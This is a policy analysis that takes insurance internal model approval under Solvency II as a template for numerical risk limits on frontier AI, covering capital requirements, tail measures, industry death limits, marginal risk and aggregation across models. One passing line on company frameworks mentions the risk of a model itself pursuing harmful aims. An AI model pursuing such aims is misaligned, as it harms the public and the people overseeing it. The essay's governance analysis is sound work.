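# Insurance internal model approval as a template for numerical risk limits on frontier AI

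## How insurers' capital models are approved and what is proposed for frontier AI

Internal model approval is the procedure by which an insurance supervisor permits an insurer to calculate its capital requirement with its own model of its possible losses. It is part of Solvency II, the European Union's rules on the financial soundness of insurers, in force since 2016. The United Kingdom now has its own version. The capital requirement depends on losses the insurer has seldom or never had, such as those from a storm worse than any on record or a market crash during a pandemic. Claims records contain too little data on such events, so experts have to supply what is missing. The law therefore covers how the insurer builds, documents, tests and uses the model, and the insurer may rely on the result only after satisfying a supervisor on each of these points.

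Some writers on AI governance want frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to be required to keep their estimated risk of causing serious harm below a stated number. Much of any such estimate would rest on expert judgement, and the developer would know far more about its models than anyone checking its figures. Insurance supervisors have dealt with both problems for years, so their procedure is worth examining, including the parts that do not carry over to AI.

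### Why insurers hold capital

An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims. It sets money aside for the claims it expects, but claims can exceed that amount and investments can fall, so it also needs a cushion of its own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the founding law of Solvency II, ranks protecting policyholders above every other aim of supervision, including financial stability.

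The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the capital an insurer must hold to absorb the loss it should exceed in only one year out of 200. With that capital, the insurer should have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months. The SCR is a value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm exceeds with a stated probability over a stated period. If L is the fall in the insurer's own funds over the coming year, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 0.005. For example, if an insurer has a 0.5% chance of losing more than €400 million in the year, according to its model, its SCR is €400 million. Insurers must recalculate the SCR at least annually, and sooner if their risks change significantly.

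An insurer that falls below its SCR can keep operating, but under EU law it must tell the supervisor immediately, submit a recovery plan within two months and meet the requirement again within six months, a period the supervisor can extend. A lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, corresponds to an 85% confidence level over one year and must stay between 25% and 45% of the SCR. An insurer that falls below this minimum has three months to meet it again, and the supervisor must withdraw its licence if its rescue plan is clearly inadequate or fails.

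Most insurers hold capital well above either threshold. Robert Chaplin of the law firm Skadden reports in *The Standard Formula*, a 2024 guide, that supervisors now generally expect a firm to aim for about 130% of its SCR if it has a strong parent company, and 150% or more if it stands alone. Listed insurers typically hold over 180%. On Chaplin's reading, the SCR has become a kind of minimum, and the firm's own target now serves the purpose that legislators intended for the SCR.

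An insurer that has breached its SCR can raise more capital or take on less risk. An AI developer under a limit on the harm itself could only take on less risk, because holding more capital doesn't make a mass-casualty attack less likely.

### The standard formula and the alternative

By default, an insurer uses the standard formula, a calculation set by regulation. It calculates its exposure to each category of risk separately and then combines the results; Chaplin counts seven categories with 22 sub-categories. Legislators meant the formula to suit most insurers and accepted that it would misjudge some. A firm with an unusual book of business can apply to use an internal model instead. A full model replaces the whole formula, while a partial model replaces one or more of its components, such as a single risk module or the charge for operational risk. A partial model can cover the whole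 business or only certain major units.

Partial models give firms an incentive to model only the risks for which their own figure is lower than the standard formula's. The European Parliament and Council therefore required the applicant to justify the limited scope and to show that the resulting SCR reflects its risks more appropriately and that the model fits into the rest of the formula. In some cases the supervisor can also ask for a plan to extend the model to the parts left out.

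The supervisor can order an insurer to use an internal model if the insurer's risks depart significantly from the standard formula's assumptions. Once a firm has approval, it cannot go back to the formula without good reason and the supervisor's consent, so it cannot switch each year to whichever method gives the lower capital requirement. The supervisor can also ask a firm with an approved model to estimate what the standard formula would have produced.

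Insurers want to use their own models because the capital requirement then follows their actual risks and is often lower. According to Chaplin, building a model typically costs tens of millions even for a mid-sized company and hundreds of millions for a large one, and the application file usually runs to thousands of pages. The supervisor has six months to decide once the application is complete, but drafts go back and forth beforehand, and the whole process is likely to take up to a year. Sometimes the capital requirement doesn't fall, because supervisors tend to use the process to push cautious assumptions into the parts of the model that worry them. Chaplin advises insurers, and a supervisor might describe this last point differently.

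When a supervisor rejects an insurer's internal model, the insurer goes back to the standard formula, whose result anyone with the firm's accounts can calculate. AI has no standard formula, so a supervisor who rejected a developer's risk estimate would have to use that estimate anyway, produce a separate one, or apply a rule that doesn't require a number.

### What a model must satisfy

An insurer's capital model produces a probability distribution forecast, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes over the coming year. The European Parliament and Council set requirements that any method of producing this forecast must meet, but they did not prescribe a particular method.

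| Requirement | Article | What the insurer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use test | 120 | Show that it uses the model widely in its governance, its risk management and its decisions about capital |
| Statistical quality | 121 | Use sound methods, assumptions it can justify and accurate, complete, appropriate data, and cover every material risk |
| Calibration | 122 | Arrive at an SCR that protects policyholders as well as the 1-in-200 standard does |
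| Profit and loss attribution | 123 | Review each year where profits and losses came from, and show how the model's risk categories explain them |
| Validation | 124 | Test the model regularly against experience and new data, and check how far the results move when key assumptions change |
| Documentation | 125 | Write down the design, theory and assumptions, and the circumstances in which the model does not work effectively |
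| External models and data | 126 | Meet all the same requirements for anything it obtains from a third party |

The insurer has to send documentary evidence that its model meets the requirements of Articles 120 to 125. The supervisor must also find the insurer's systems for identifying, measuring, monitoring, managing and reporting risk adequate, so it should reject even a good model if the insurer is badly run. The insurer's board has to approve the application, and the supervisor approves the model together with a policy for future changes to it.

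In the preamble to Solvency II, the European Parliament and Council accepted that some risks "may only be properly addressed through governance requirements", and insurers have separate duties on risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work in addition to the capital requirement. The capital requirement was never meant to be the only safeguard, which matters when people cite Solvency II as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI risk.

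### The layers of rules

Articles 112 to 127 of the Directive form the top layer. They are short, and the European Parliament and Council left the detail to the European Commission, which supplied it in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35. This second layer binds insurers directly. For example, it turns the use test into specific things a supervisor can check, such as whether the board regularly discusses the model's results. The third layer is guidelines from EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates insurance supervision. National supervisors, who make the decisions on models, must either follow a guideline or explain why they do not.

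Since Brexit, the UK has moved its version into the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers and banks there. Alongside the rulebook, supervisory statement SS1/24 sets out how the PRA expects firms to meet the internal model requirements, SS17/16 covers model changes and the role of non-executive directors, and statement of policy SoP3/24 describes how the PRA grants permissions and monitors models afterwards.

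The UK departs from the EU text mainly in how it treats imperfect models. In the EU, a capital add-on, which is extra capital on top of the calculated figure, is a last resort for exceptional cases. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *PS2/24* (2024), which settled the UK reform, cut the number of prescriptive model requirements and created two safeguards that the PRA can attach to a permission as conditions. One is a capital add-on for a remaining limitation in the model, and the other is a requirement on how the firm uses the model. The PRA can thus approve a model with a known weakness and require extra capital to cover it. Before, it mostly had to approve or reject a model outright. Some insurers worried that the add-ons would raise capital requirements across the industry, and the PRA replied that it had no such aim. It also dropped a plan to make firms disclose these particular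 add-ons and will publish a summary report instead. Firms had until the end of 2024 to adapt.

### The 2027 reform and the guideline deletions

The EU rules are changing too. Directive (EU) 2025/2 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269 amend the first two layers from 30 January 2027. Most of the changes that EIOPA (2026) described in July 2026 have little to do with model approval. The reform alters how insurers value long-term liabilities and count diversification between certain portfolios, and it gives supervisors new powers over firms that are short of cash. One change does affect the models of insurers that let the discount rate on their liabilities adjust to market stress inside the simulation, which reduces the simulated losses. On the same date, a stricter opinion on how supervisors should assess this practice, set out in EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Opinion on internal models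 with DVA* (2025), replaces EIOPA's 2017 opinion. The article numbers and wording in the table above date from 2009, so a firm applying after January 2027 needs to check them against the amended text.

In April EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation on shortening the third layer, the guidelines. It covers 13 sets containing 294 individual guidelines and is part of a wider effort to cut EIOPA's guidance by at least a quarter where possible. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, puts the proposed deletions at around 83, or 28%. EIOPA proposed deleting some guidelines because they repeated what the amended law now contains, and others because they described practice that supervisors had already absorbed.

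Europe's actuaries objected to the second kind of reason. In the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), their professional body argued that a practice may be well established precisely because a guideline exists. Take away the text and the practice may wear away as staff leave and memories fade. The association named four internal-model guidelines it did not want to lose:

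- Guideline 3, on keeping the supervisor's examination proportionate;
- Guideline 30, on keeping the model's use tied to the one-year horizon;
- Guideline 60, under which supervisors must raise substantial concerns early in the approval process;
- Guideline 62, under which supervisors in different countries must align their reviews and share findings.

The association gave no example of a practice that decayed after its guideline was removed, so its argument rests on plausibility. Insurance Europe (2026), the industry's federation, lent it support despite having reason to want fewer rules. In a response under the same title, the federation welcomed simplification in general but asked for particular care with internal models. It pointed out that deleting a guideline does not reduce a firm's burden if the legal duty behind it remains, and may add to that burden if the firm must now guess what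 the supervisor wants.

It is unclear whether EIOPA kept the four guidelines. The consultation closed on 8 July, and its page, EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), has the April paper but no final report. On 29 September an article in the Spanish trade press, Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, reported that EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third. EIOPA had finished only nine sets before April, so the 25 probably include the 13 from the consultation, but the article does not mention the internal-model guidelines.

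The actuaries' argument is, if anything, stronger for an AI regime. EIOPA can point to ten years of supervisory practice that might continue after the text is gone. Nobody has yet supervised a developer's risk model, so a new authority would have no established practice to cover what its rules left out.

### Three kinds of AI threshold

Rules for frontier AI, and the safety policies that developers write for themselves, use three sorts of trigger.

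A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute is easy to measure and developers know the figure in advance, but it is a rough indicator of what a model can do and an even weaker one of how people will use it.

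A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safety measures. A typical one is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. This comes closer to what people worry about, and developers can test for it, but it is still a proxy for risk. If one company offers its model only through a monitored service and another lets anyone download an equally capable model, both models reach the same threshold, though the chance of a disaster may be very different.

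A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. It might cap how much a model may raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. The case for stating the limit as a number is that it makes explicit a judgement about acceptable risk that a capability threshold also contains but can leave unstated. A number also lets a regulator compare one developer with another, or an AI risk with the risks that society tolerates from aircraft and power stations.

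The argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung weighed both sides in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They added that risk thresholds could play a more direct role if the estimates improve. A regime that held a developer to its risk estimate today would go further than they recommended.

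A risk threshold that the developer checks with its own estimate resembles the SCR under an insurer's internal model. Compute and capability thresholds are the closest equivalent to the standard formula, because an outsider can apply them without trusting the developer's model of the world. The analogy is loose, however. The standard formula and an internal model both produce an amount of money, so a supervisor can compare the two and ask why they differ. A capability test shows whether an AI model can do something, so its result can't be compared in the same way with the developer's risk estimate, which is a probability.

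In model approval, an AI developer has the same role as an insurer under Solvency II. A public supervisor examines the developer's risk estimate but loses no money if the estimate is wrong. Liability insurance for AI companies is a separate proposal, in which an insurer judges the developer's risk, charges a premium and pays for harm the developer causes, so the insurer's own money is at stake.

No author appears to have worked out the Solvency II comparison for frontier AI in detail. Unless a source is named, any statement here about what the insurance rules would require of a developer at each step is therefore an inference from the comparison, without support from insurance law or an AI proposal.

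## Defining the limit: which harm, what probability, over what period

The SCR, defined in Article 101(3) of the Directive, has three elements: a quantity (the insurer's basic own funds), a confidence level (99.5%) and a period (one year). A limit on AI risk would need the same three elements, plus several that an insurer doesn't need because its losses are all financial and appear on its own balance sheet.

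### The quantity and the period

A one-year test can cover slow harms because insurers must value their liabilities at what another insurer would charge to take them over today. A loss therefore counts as soon as it becomes foreseeable, even if the insurer pays much later. If new medical evidence adds €50 million to the present value of the claims an insurer expects to pay over the next 20 years, its own funds fall by the full €50 million this year.

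A limit on deaths in a single year leaves out later deaths that result from that year's use of a model. If someone uses an AI model in 2027 to plan an attack and carries it out in 2029, the deaths fall outside a limit for 2027. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a 12-month window would fit the business cycle but could miss biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. The limit could instead count the attacks that result from a year of model use, whenever they happen.

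Other details of the SCR are easier to apply to AI. The SCR covers the business an insurer expects to write over the next 12 months as well as its existing business, so a developer's estimate would have to cover the models it plans to release during the year. The SCR covers only "quantifiable risks". Legislators left out risks from strategic decisions and reputation.

### Who chose 1 in 200, and why

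The 99.5% figure began as a working hypothesis in a consultation document of July 2005. Supervisors from 24 countries then took part in a trial of the new rules. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report* (2007) compared 99.5% with a stricter and a looser standard. Commission staff believed that 99.5% corresponded roughly to a BBB credit rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with good capital adequacy. A stricter standard would have protected policyholders better, but raised insurers' costs and weakened them against foreign competitors. A looser one would have done the reverse. The trial suggested that the industry as a whole already held enough capital, although some small firms would have to raise more.

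Nobody seems to have asked policyholders what chance of failure they would accept. The 0.5% figure was a compromise based on credit ratings and what firms already did. Bank rules of the time used a 99.9% confidence level for credit and operational risk, usually on grounds of financial stability. This history gives an AI regulator no reason to borrow 0.5%, but it shows that a legislature can agree on a number without first settling what risk is ethically acceptable.

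Commission staff said the standard could mean either that a given insurer fails once in 200 years or that one insurer in 200 fails each year. On the second reading, the expected number of failures grows with the number of insurers, because Solvency II limits each firm's risk but not the total across firms. If every firm held exactly its SCR, a market of 400 insurers would average two failures a year and a market of 4,000 would average 20.

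### What value at risk leaves out

Value at risk is the loss at which the worst 0.5% of years begins, and it does not measure how large losses are beyond that point. For example, two insurers could each have a 1-in-200 loss of €100 million and hold capital exactly equal to their SCR. In years with larger losses, insurer A could lose €120 million on average and insurer B €900 million.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
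| --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | €100 million | €100 million |
| Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years | €120 million | €900 million |
| Average amount its capital can't cover in such a year | €20 million | €800 million |
| The same shortfall averaged over all years | €0.1 million | €4 million |

The two firms have the same capital requirement, yet B exposes its policyholders to 40 times the expected shortfall.

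Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the quantile, is the usual remedy. With L again as the fall in own funds over the year, and α as the confidence level:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of VaR_u(L) for u from α to 1

Here VaR_u(L) is the value at risk at confidence level u, the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − u.

At the same 99.5% level, a rule based on expected shortfall would require €120 million from A and €900 million from B. It would also correct another flaw in value at risk. As Boonen mentions in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for Life Insurance Companies*, value at risk is not sub-additive, meaning that the figure for a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. For example, if two independent risks each have a 0.4% chance of costing €100 million, each alone has a 99.5% value at risk of zero, because 0.4% is below the 0.5% cut-off.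 Together they have a 0.8% chance of at least one loss, so the combined value at risk is €100 million, and a firm holding both could reduce its requirement to zero by splitting into two firms.

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, uses expected shortfall to calculate the capital an insurer needs for the coming year. Its Swiss Solvency Test takes the average loss in the worst 1% of years (FINMA, 2008). FINMA publicly describes the aim as surviving a once-in-a-century event (*The Swiss Solvency Test*, 2018). This slightly understates the requirement, because the average loss in the worst 1% of years is larger than the loss at the threshold of that 1%.

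The difference between the Swiss and EU standards depends on the shape of the tail. If losses followed a normal distribution, the two figures would be nearly the same, with the EU figure 2.58 standard deviations above the mean and the Swiss figure 2.67. If the chance of exceeding a loss fell only with the square of its size, as it can for catastrophes, the Swiss figure would be 41% higher than the EU figure. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* treats the principles of the two regimes as equivalent, which is about right for a firm with mild tails.

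The EU chose value at risk even though Commission staff conceded that expected shortfall was better in theory. They argued that most insurers already used value at risk, and that expected shortfall was harder to implement properly and so more prone to modelling error. The concern about error was reasonable, because the average loss beyond the 1-in-200 level depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. Legislators kept value at risk as the benchmark, but Article 122 lets a firm use another measure or period in its internal model if policyholders are equally well protected.

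An AI limit such as "no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people" also ignores how far deaths exceed the threshold. Two models could both meet it even if the worst plausible outcome is a few thousand deaths for one and millions for the other. A limit on average deaths in events beyond the threshold would distinguish them, but the most extreme scenarios would dominate the average, and experts disagree most about those. Regulators of dangerous industries usually set several limits instead, with a lower permitted frequency for each larger number of deaths. Plotting the permitted frequency (F) against the number of deaths (N) gives an F/N curve. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators use such curves for deaths far more often than a single pair of frequency and number of deaths.

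### A buffer for losses and a cap on harm

The largest difference between the SCR and an AI limit is that Solvency II fixes a probability and calculates the capital an insurer must hold, whereas an AI limit would fix both the probability and the severity of harm. An insurer that wants to double its exposure to storms may do so if it holds enough capital. An AI developer would have to show that its estimated probability of harm that severe is below the limit. A developer above the limit could not comply by holding more capital and would have to change the model, its safeguards or who can use it.

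The victims differ too. Policyholders have a contractual claim to money, which the insurer's buffer supplies. The European Commission justified supervision partly because policyholders know less than the insurer about its ability to pay. People who die in an attack that an AI model made easier may never have used the model, and money can't bring them back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) does not count risk transfer, such as insurance, as mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm. A buffer could still help with purely economic damage, such as losses from a cyberattack on a payment system, and a regime might sensibly combine a capital requirement for those losses with a cap on deaths.

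Supervisors also have to correct for errors differently. An insurer that underestimates its 1-in-200 loss by a quarter holds €300 million in capital instead of the €400 million it needs, and a supervisor who suspects this can demand the missing €100 million. If an AI developer underestimates a probability tenfold, there is no capital requirement to raise, so a supervisor who distrusts the estimate can only require a wider margin below the limit or tighter safeguards.

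For these reasons the better precedents for the number itself come from industries that can kill bystanders.

### Limits on deaths in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries:

| Industry | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
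| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation and nuclear figures measure different things, so the smaller aviation number doesn't show that aviation's limit is stricter. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year at exactly one such failure per billion hours would average one failure a century. The nuclear figure is an individual's yearly risk from a plant. Anyone copying a limit from another industry must first convert it to the unit of exposure used for AI, but nobody has settled on that unit. It could be a year of a model's availability, a model release or a billion queries.

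The frequency that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. Regulators agree much more closely on the limit for an individual's risk of death, and many use 1 in a million a year. Most of them seem to have copied the figure from other industries. Few have weighed costs against benefits systematically, although maritime regulators have tried, using a ratio of benefits to deaths taken from aviation.

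Several of these regimes have two limits. Above the higher limit, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Below the lower limit, the regulator accepts the risk. Solvency II also has two levels, and legislators described the lower one, the Minimum Capital Requirement, as the point below which policyholders face an "unacceptable level of risk". An AI regime with two limits would depend less on a single uncertain estimate, because a developer near either limit would already be under pressure to do more.

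### Proposals and rules for AI

Koessler and colleagues see three other advantages in risk thresholds besides explicitness. A regulator can set the same limit for deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds for the two may tolerate quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company that fixes the limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Developers also stay free to choose how they reduce the risk, so a regulator doesn't write today's immature safeguards into law.

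One argument against risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are weak, partly because there have been few past incidents and partly because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers. A general-purpose technology also has too many uses for anyone to foresee every consequence. Finally, a binding limit gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk. Studies cited by Grochola and Schluetter (2023) found banks choosing and calibrating models to make their risk look smaller.

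They therefore advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A developer whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. Breaching the SCR, by contrast, has automatic legal consequences, which supervisors can accept because they have already approved the model. Approval might make an AI risk estimate reliable enough to trigger automatic consequences too, but only if the approval process improves the estimates, and nobody has tested whether it does for AI.

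*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, describes one option that would give the number a more direct role. Developers would model how their systems could lead to harm, independent experts would audit that work, and regulators would compare the results with a preset risk tolerance when deciding whether to certify a system for deployment. This is close to internal model approval. The paper leaves the level of tolerance to policymakers. All five of the other fields it reviews, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which prohibit certain events or require certain safeguards regardless of probability. A numerical AI limit would probably need such requirements too. Current AI systems are too opaque to support strong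 guarantees, so the paper recommends more work on systems whose safety developers can prove.

Existing rules set no common numerical limit. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can sign a Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Each signatory sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of model capability. Signatories may add risk estimates, but the Code prescribes no probability. They must also model the risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods, and they found no consensus on what the methods are.

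California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a stated probability is a commitment they can later be accused of breaking.

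### What companies' frameworks state

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, though Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Magic received 10% on that criterion for partial steps. On setting a risk tolerance overall, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine scored below 10%.

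Some companies put a figure on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such an attack with 200 deaths would meet xAI's figure but not OpenAI's. Neither company gives the probability it would accept. Google DeepMind scored lower because it ties its thresholds to "severe harm" without defining the term, and it sets no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims.

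The evaluation has limits. The researchers all work at SaferAI, which favours quantified tolerances and helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and they derived their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. They also judged only what companies had published, so a company with an internal figure would get no credit for it. Anthropic replaced its policy after the evaluation, in February 2026. But the lack of any stated probability doesn't depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria. On this evidence, a regulator starting from the industry's own numbers would have found some severities but no probabilities.

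### Absolute or marginal risk

Attackers were building weapons and breaking into computers before AI, so a limit has to specify whether it applies to the total risk or only to the increase a model causes, its marginal risk. For harms that already exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on marginal risk, and it seems odd to hold a developer accountable for attacks its model didn't contribute to. They add that the increase should be expressed in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

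If a limit measures each model's added risk against the risk at the time of its release, the baseline rises with every release and total risk can keep growing. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in a million without AI, and a rule allows each new model to add 1 in a million. If twenty models each add the full amount, the chance rises to 30 in a million, triple the original risk, even though every developer has complied.

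If two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, withdrawing one barely reduces the risk, because attackers switch to the other. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, although withdrawing both models would remove a real danger.

Companies have written such reasoning into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's May 2025 policy that allowed each company to judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practice. Anthropic wrote that if a rival released dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, Anthropic's own added risk "would be small" and it might lower its required safeguards. Meta's criteria likewise applied only to models that "uniquely enable" a threat. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

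The companies' argument has some force, because if an equally dangerous model is already free to download, keeping a second one off the market gains little safety and has a commercial cost. But the argument covers only one company's decision, and a regulator has to consider all of them at once. Insurance law doesn't let an insurer hold less capital because its rivals are badly capitalised. A workable compromise would measure the increase in risk against a fixed baseline, such as the risk on a stated date before the regime began, and bar developers from subtracting the risk that other companies' models have added since. The increases would count towards a common ceiling.

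### Sharing a ceiling among ten models

Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that frontier AI causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This ceiling is lenient, because the UK deems that level of risk unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. If ten models are in use and the regulator divides the ceiling equally among them, each model's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year.

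The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so ten shares of 1 in 100,000 keep the total within 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the events have shared causes, which change how likely they are to happen together.

| How the ten risks relate | Chance of at least one event in a year | Expected events a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They never coincide | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
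| They are independent | Very slightly below 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| One cause triggers all ten together | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |

A shared cause might be a technique that defeats the safeguards of every model at once. In the bottom row, which assumes such a cause, a bad year is ten times rarer but brings ten events and at least 10,000 deaths. Adding the shares therefore gives a cautious estimate of the chance that any event happens, but may understate how severe a bad year would be. This is another reason to set a separate limit for larger death tolls.

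The inequality also assumes that every event appears in at least one developer's estimate. Suppose an attacker plans with one model and writes the necessary software with another. If developers report only the harm their model could cause alone, nobody counts this attack. If such joint attacks have a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000, the true total could reach 1.5 in 10,000 while all ten developers stay within their shares. If each developer instead reports every event to which its model contributes, the sum counts joint attacks at least twice and overstates the risk. This is the safer error, and a regulator who sees all the files can correct it.

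Errors in the estimates can also share a cause, because developers are likely to consult many of the same experts and use similar tests. If those experts underestimate attackers tenfold, all ten estimates will be too low, and the real total could be 1 in 1,000.

Insurers using an internal model may hold less capital for risks that are unlikely to occur together, but only if the supervisor is satisfied with how they measure this effect. An AI regulator could adopt the same default and add the models' shares of the ceiling in full unless developers prove that their risks overlap. It would still have to decide what happens when an eleventh model is released. Equal shares would shrink to 1 in 110,000, so a model that met its limit in March could exceed it in April without having changed. Models that anyone can download make this harder because their developers can't recall them, so they continue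 to use up part of the ceiling.

US launch regulators once set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. This raised the total allowed risk only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but let an operator offset more of one danger with less of another. A single limit covering all of an AI developer's models would similarly let the developer offset more risk from one model with less from another.

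### What a usable limit must specify

The method for combining expert estimates can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose half of a developer's experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 10 million and half at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the share of 1 in 100,000, while the geometric mean is 1 in 100,000 and just meets it. If a rule limits "the estimated risk" without naming the statistic, whoever combines the estimates can decide whether the developer complies.

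| Element | Solvency II | What an AI limit must state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Fall in the insurer's own funds | Deaths, injuries or economic damage, with a unit for each |
| Severity | The model calculates it | One or more levels, such as 1,000 and 100,000 deaths |
| Probability | 0.5% | A figure for each severity, and any lower level below which no further effort is necessary |
| Statistic | Value at risk | The mean, the median or a cautious percentile of the estimate |
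| Period | One year, including changes in the value of later payments | The period of model use, and how long afterwards harm still counts |
| Place | The insurer's whole business | Worldwide or a named territory |
| Causation | All quantifiable risks to the firm | Whether contributing to harm is enough, and whether indirect effects count |
| Baseline | None, since the total counts | Total risk, or the increase over a fixed date |
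| Who must comply | Each insurer | Each model, each developer or all developers together |
| Aggregation | Credit for diversification if the supervisor accepts it | A plain sum, or the evidence necessary to depart from it |
| Breach | More capital or less risk, under a recovery plan | Withdrawal, stronger safeguards or a formal review, with a deadline |

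## Estimating rare losses when there is little data

To find its 1-in-200 loss, an insurer has to estimate the whole distribution of its possible losses over the coming year. Its own records are of limited help, because even a firm with 50 years of perfect data has a 78% chance of never having seen a year that bad, and its business will have changed a lot in that time. Actuaries therefore build the distribution piece by piece, using judgement at almost every step.

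### From a list of risks to a distribution

An insurer starts by listing its risks. The model must cover at least underwriting, market, credit and operational risk, plus any other risk material to the firm. For each risk, modellers usually estimate separately how often losses occur (frequency) and how large they are (severity), because the two often have different causes and data.

Suppose a property insurer has a 10% chance each year of one major flood, which always costs it at least €50 million. Modellers often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a flood costs more than x million is (50/x)^α. A smaller exponent α makes extreme losses more likely. The 1-in-200 loss is the x that solves:

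0.1 × (50/x)^α = 0.005

The estimated loss is €224 million if α is 2 and €368 million, or 65% more, if α is 1.5. In 40 years the insurer would have seen about four major floods, and with four observations the standard error of α is roughly half of α. That error is too large to distinguish 2 from 1.5, so someone has to choose the value.

Insurers write scenarios for losses that have no record at all. The same insurer might face a €300 million loss from a cyberattack on a cloud provider that many of its business customers use. Assume that α = 2 and that floods and the cyberattack are independent. If the insurer's experts put the chance of the attack at 1 in 1,000 a year, the 1-in-200 loss rises from €224 million for floods alone to €250 million for both risks together. If they put it at 1 in 100, the loss rises to €300 million. The insurer has no data that would rule out either probability.

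### Joining the risks

The insurer now has a distribution for each risk and needs one for the total. Adding up the separate 1-in-200 losses would usually overstate the requirement, because the worst years for different risks rarely coincide. The simplest correction uses correlations. If two risks have 1-in-200 losses of a and b, and their correlation is ρ, the combined figure is:

√(a² + b² + 2ρab)

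This is exact if both losses follow normal distributions centred on zero. For an insurer with a 1-in-200 loss of €300 million on underwriting and €400 million on investments, the choice of ρ matters a great deal:

| Correlation | Combined 1-in-200 loss | Reduction compared with simple addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €500 million | 29% |
| 0.25 | €557 million | 20% |
| 0.5 | €608 million | 13% |
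| 1 | €700 million | None |

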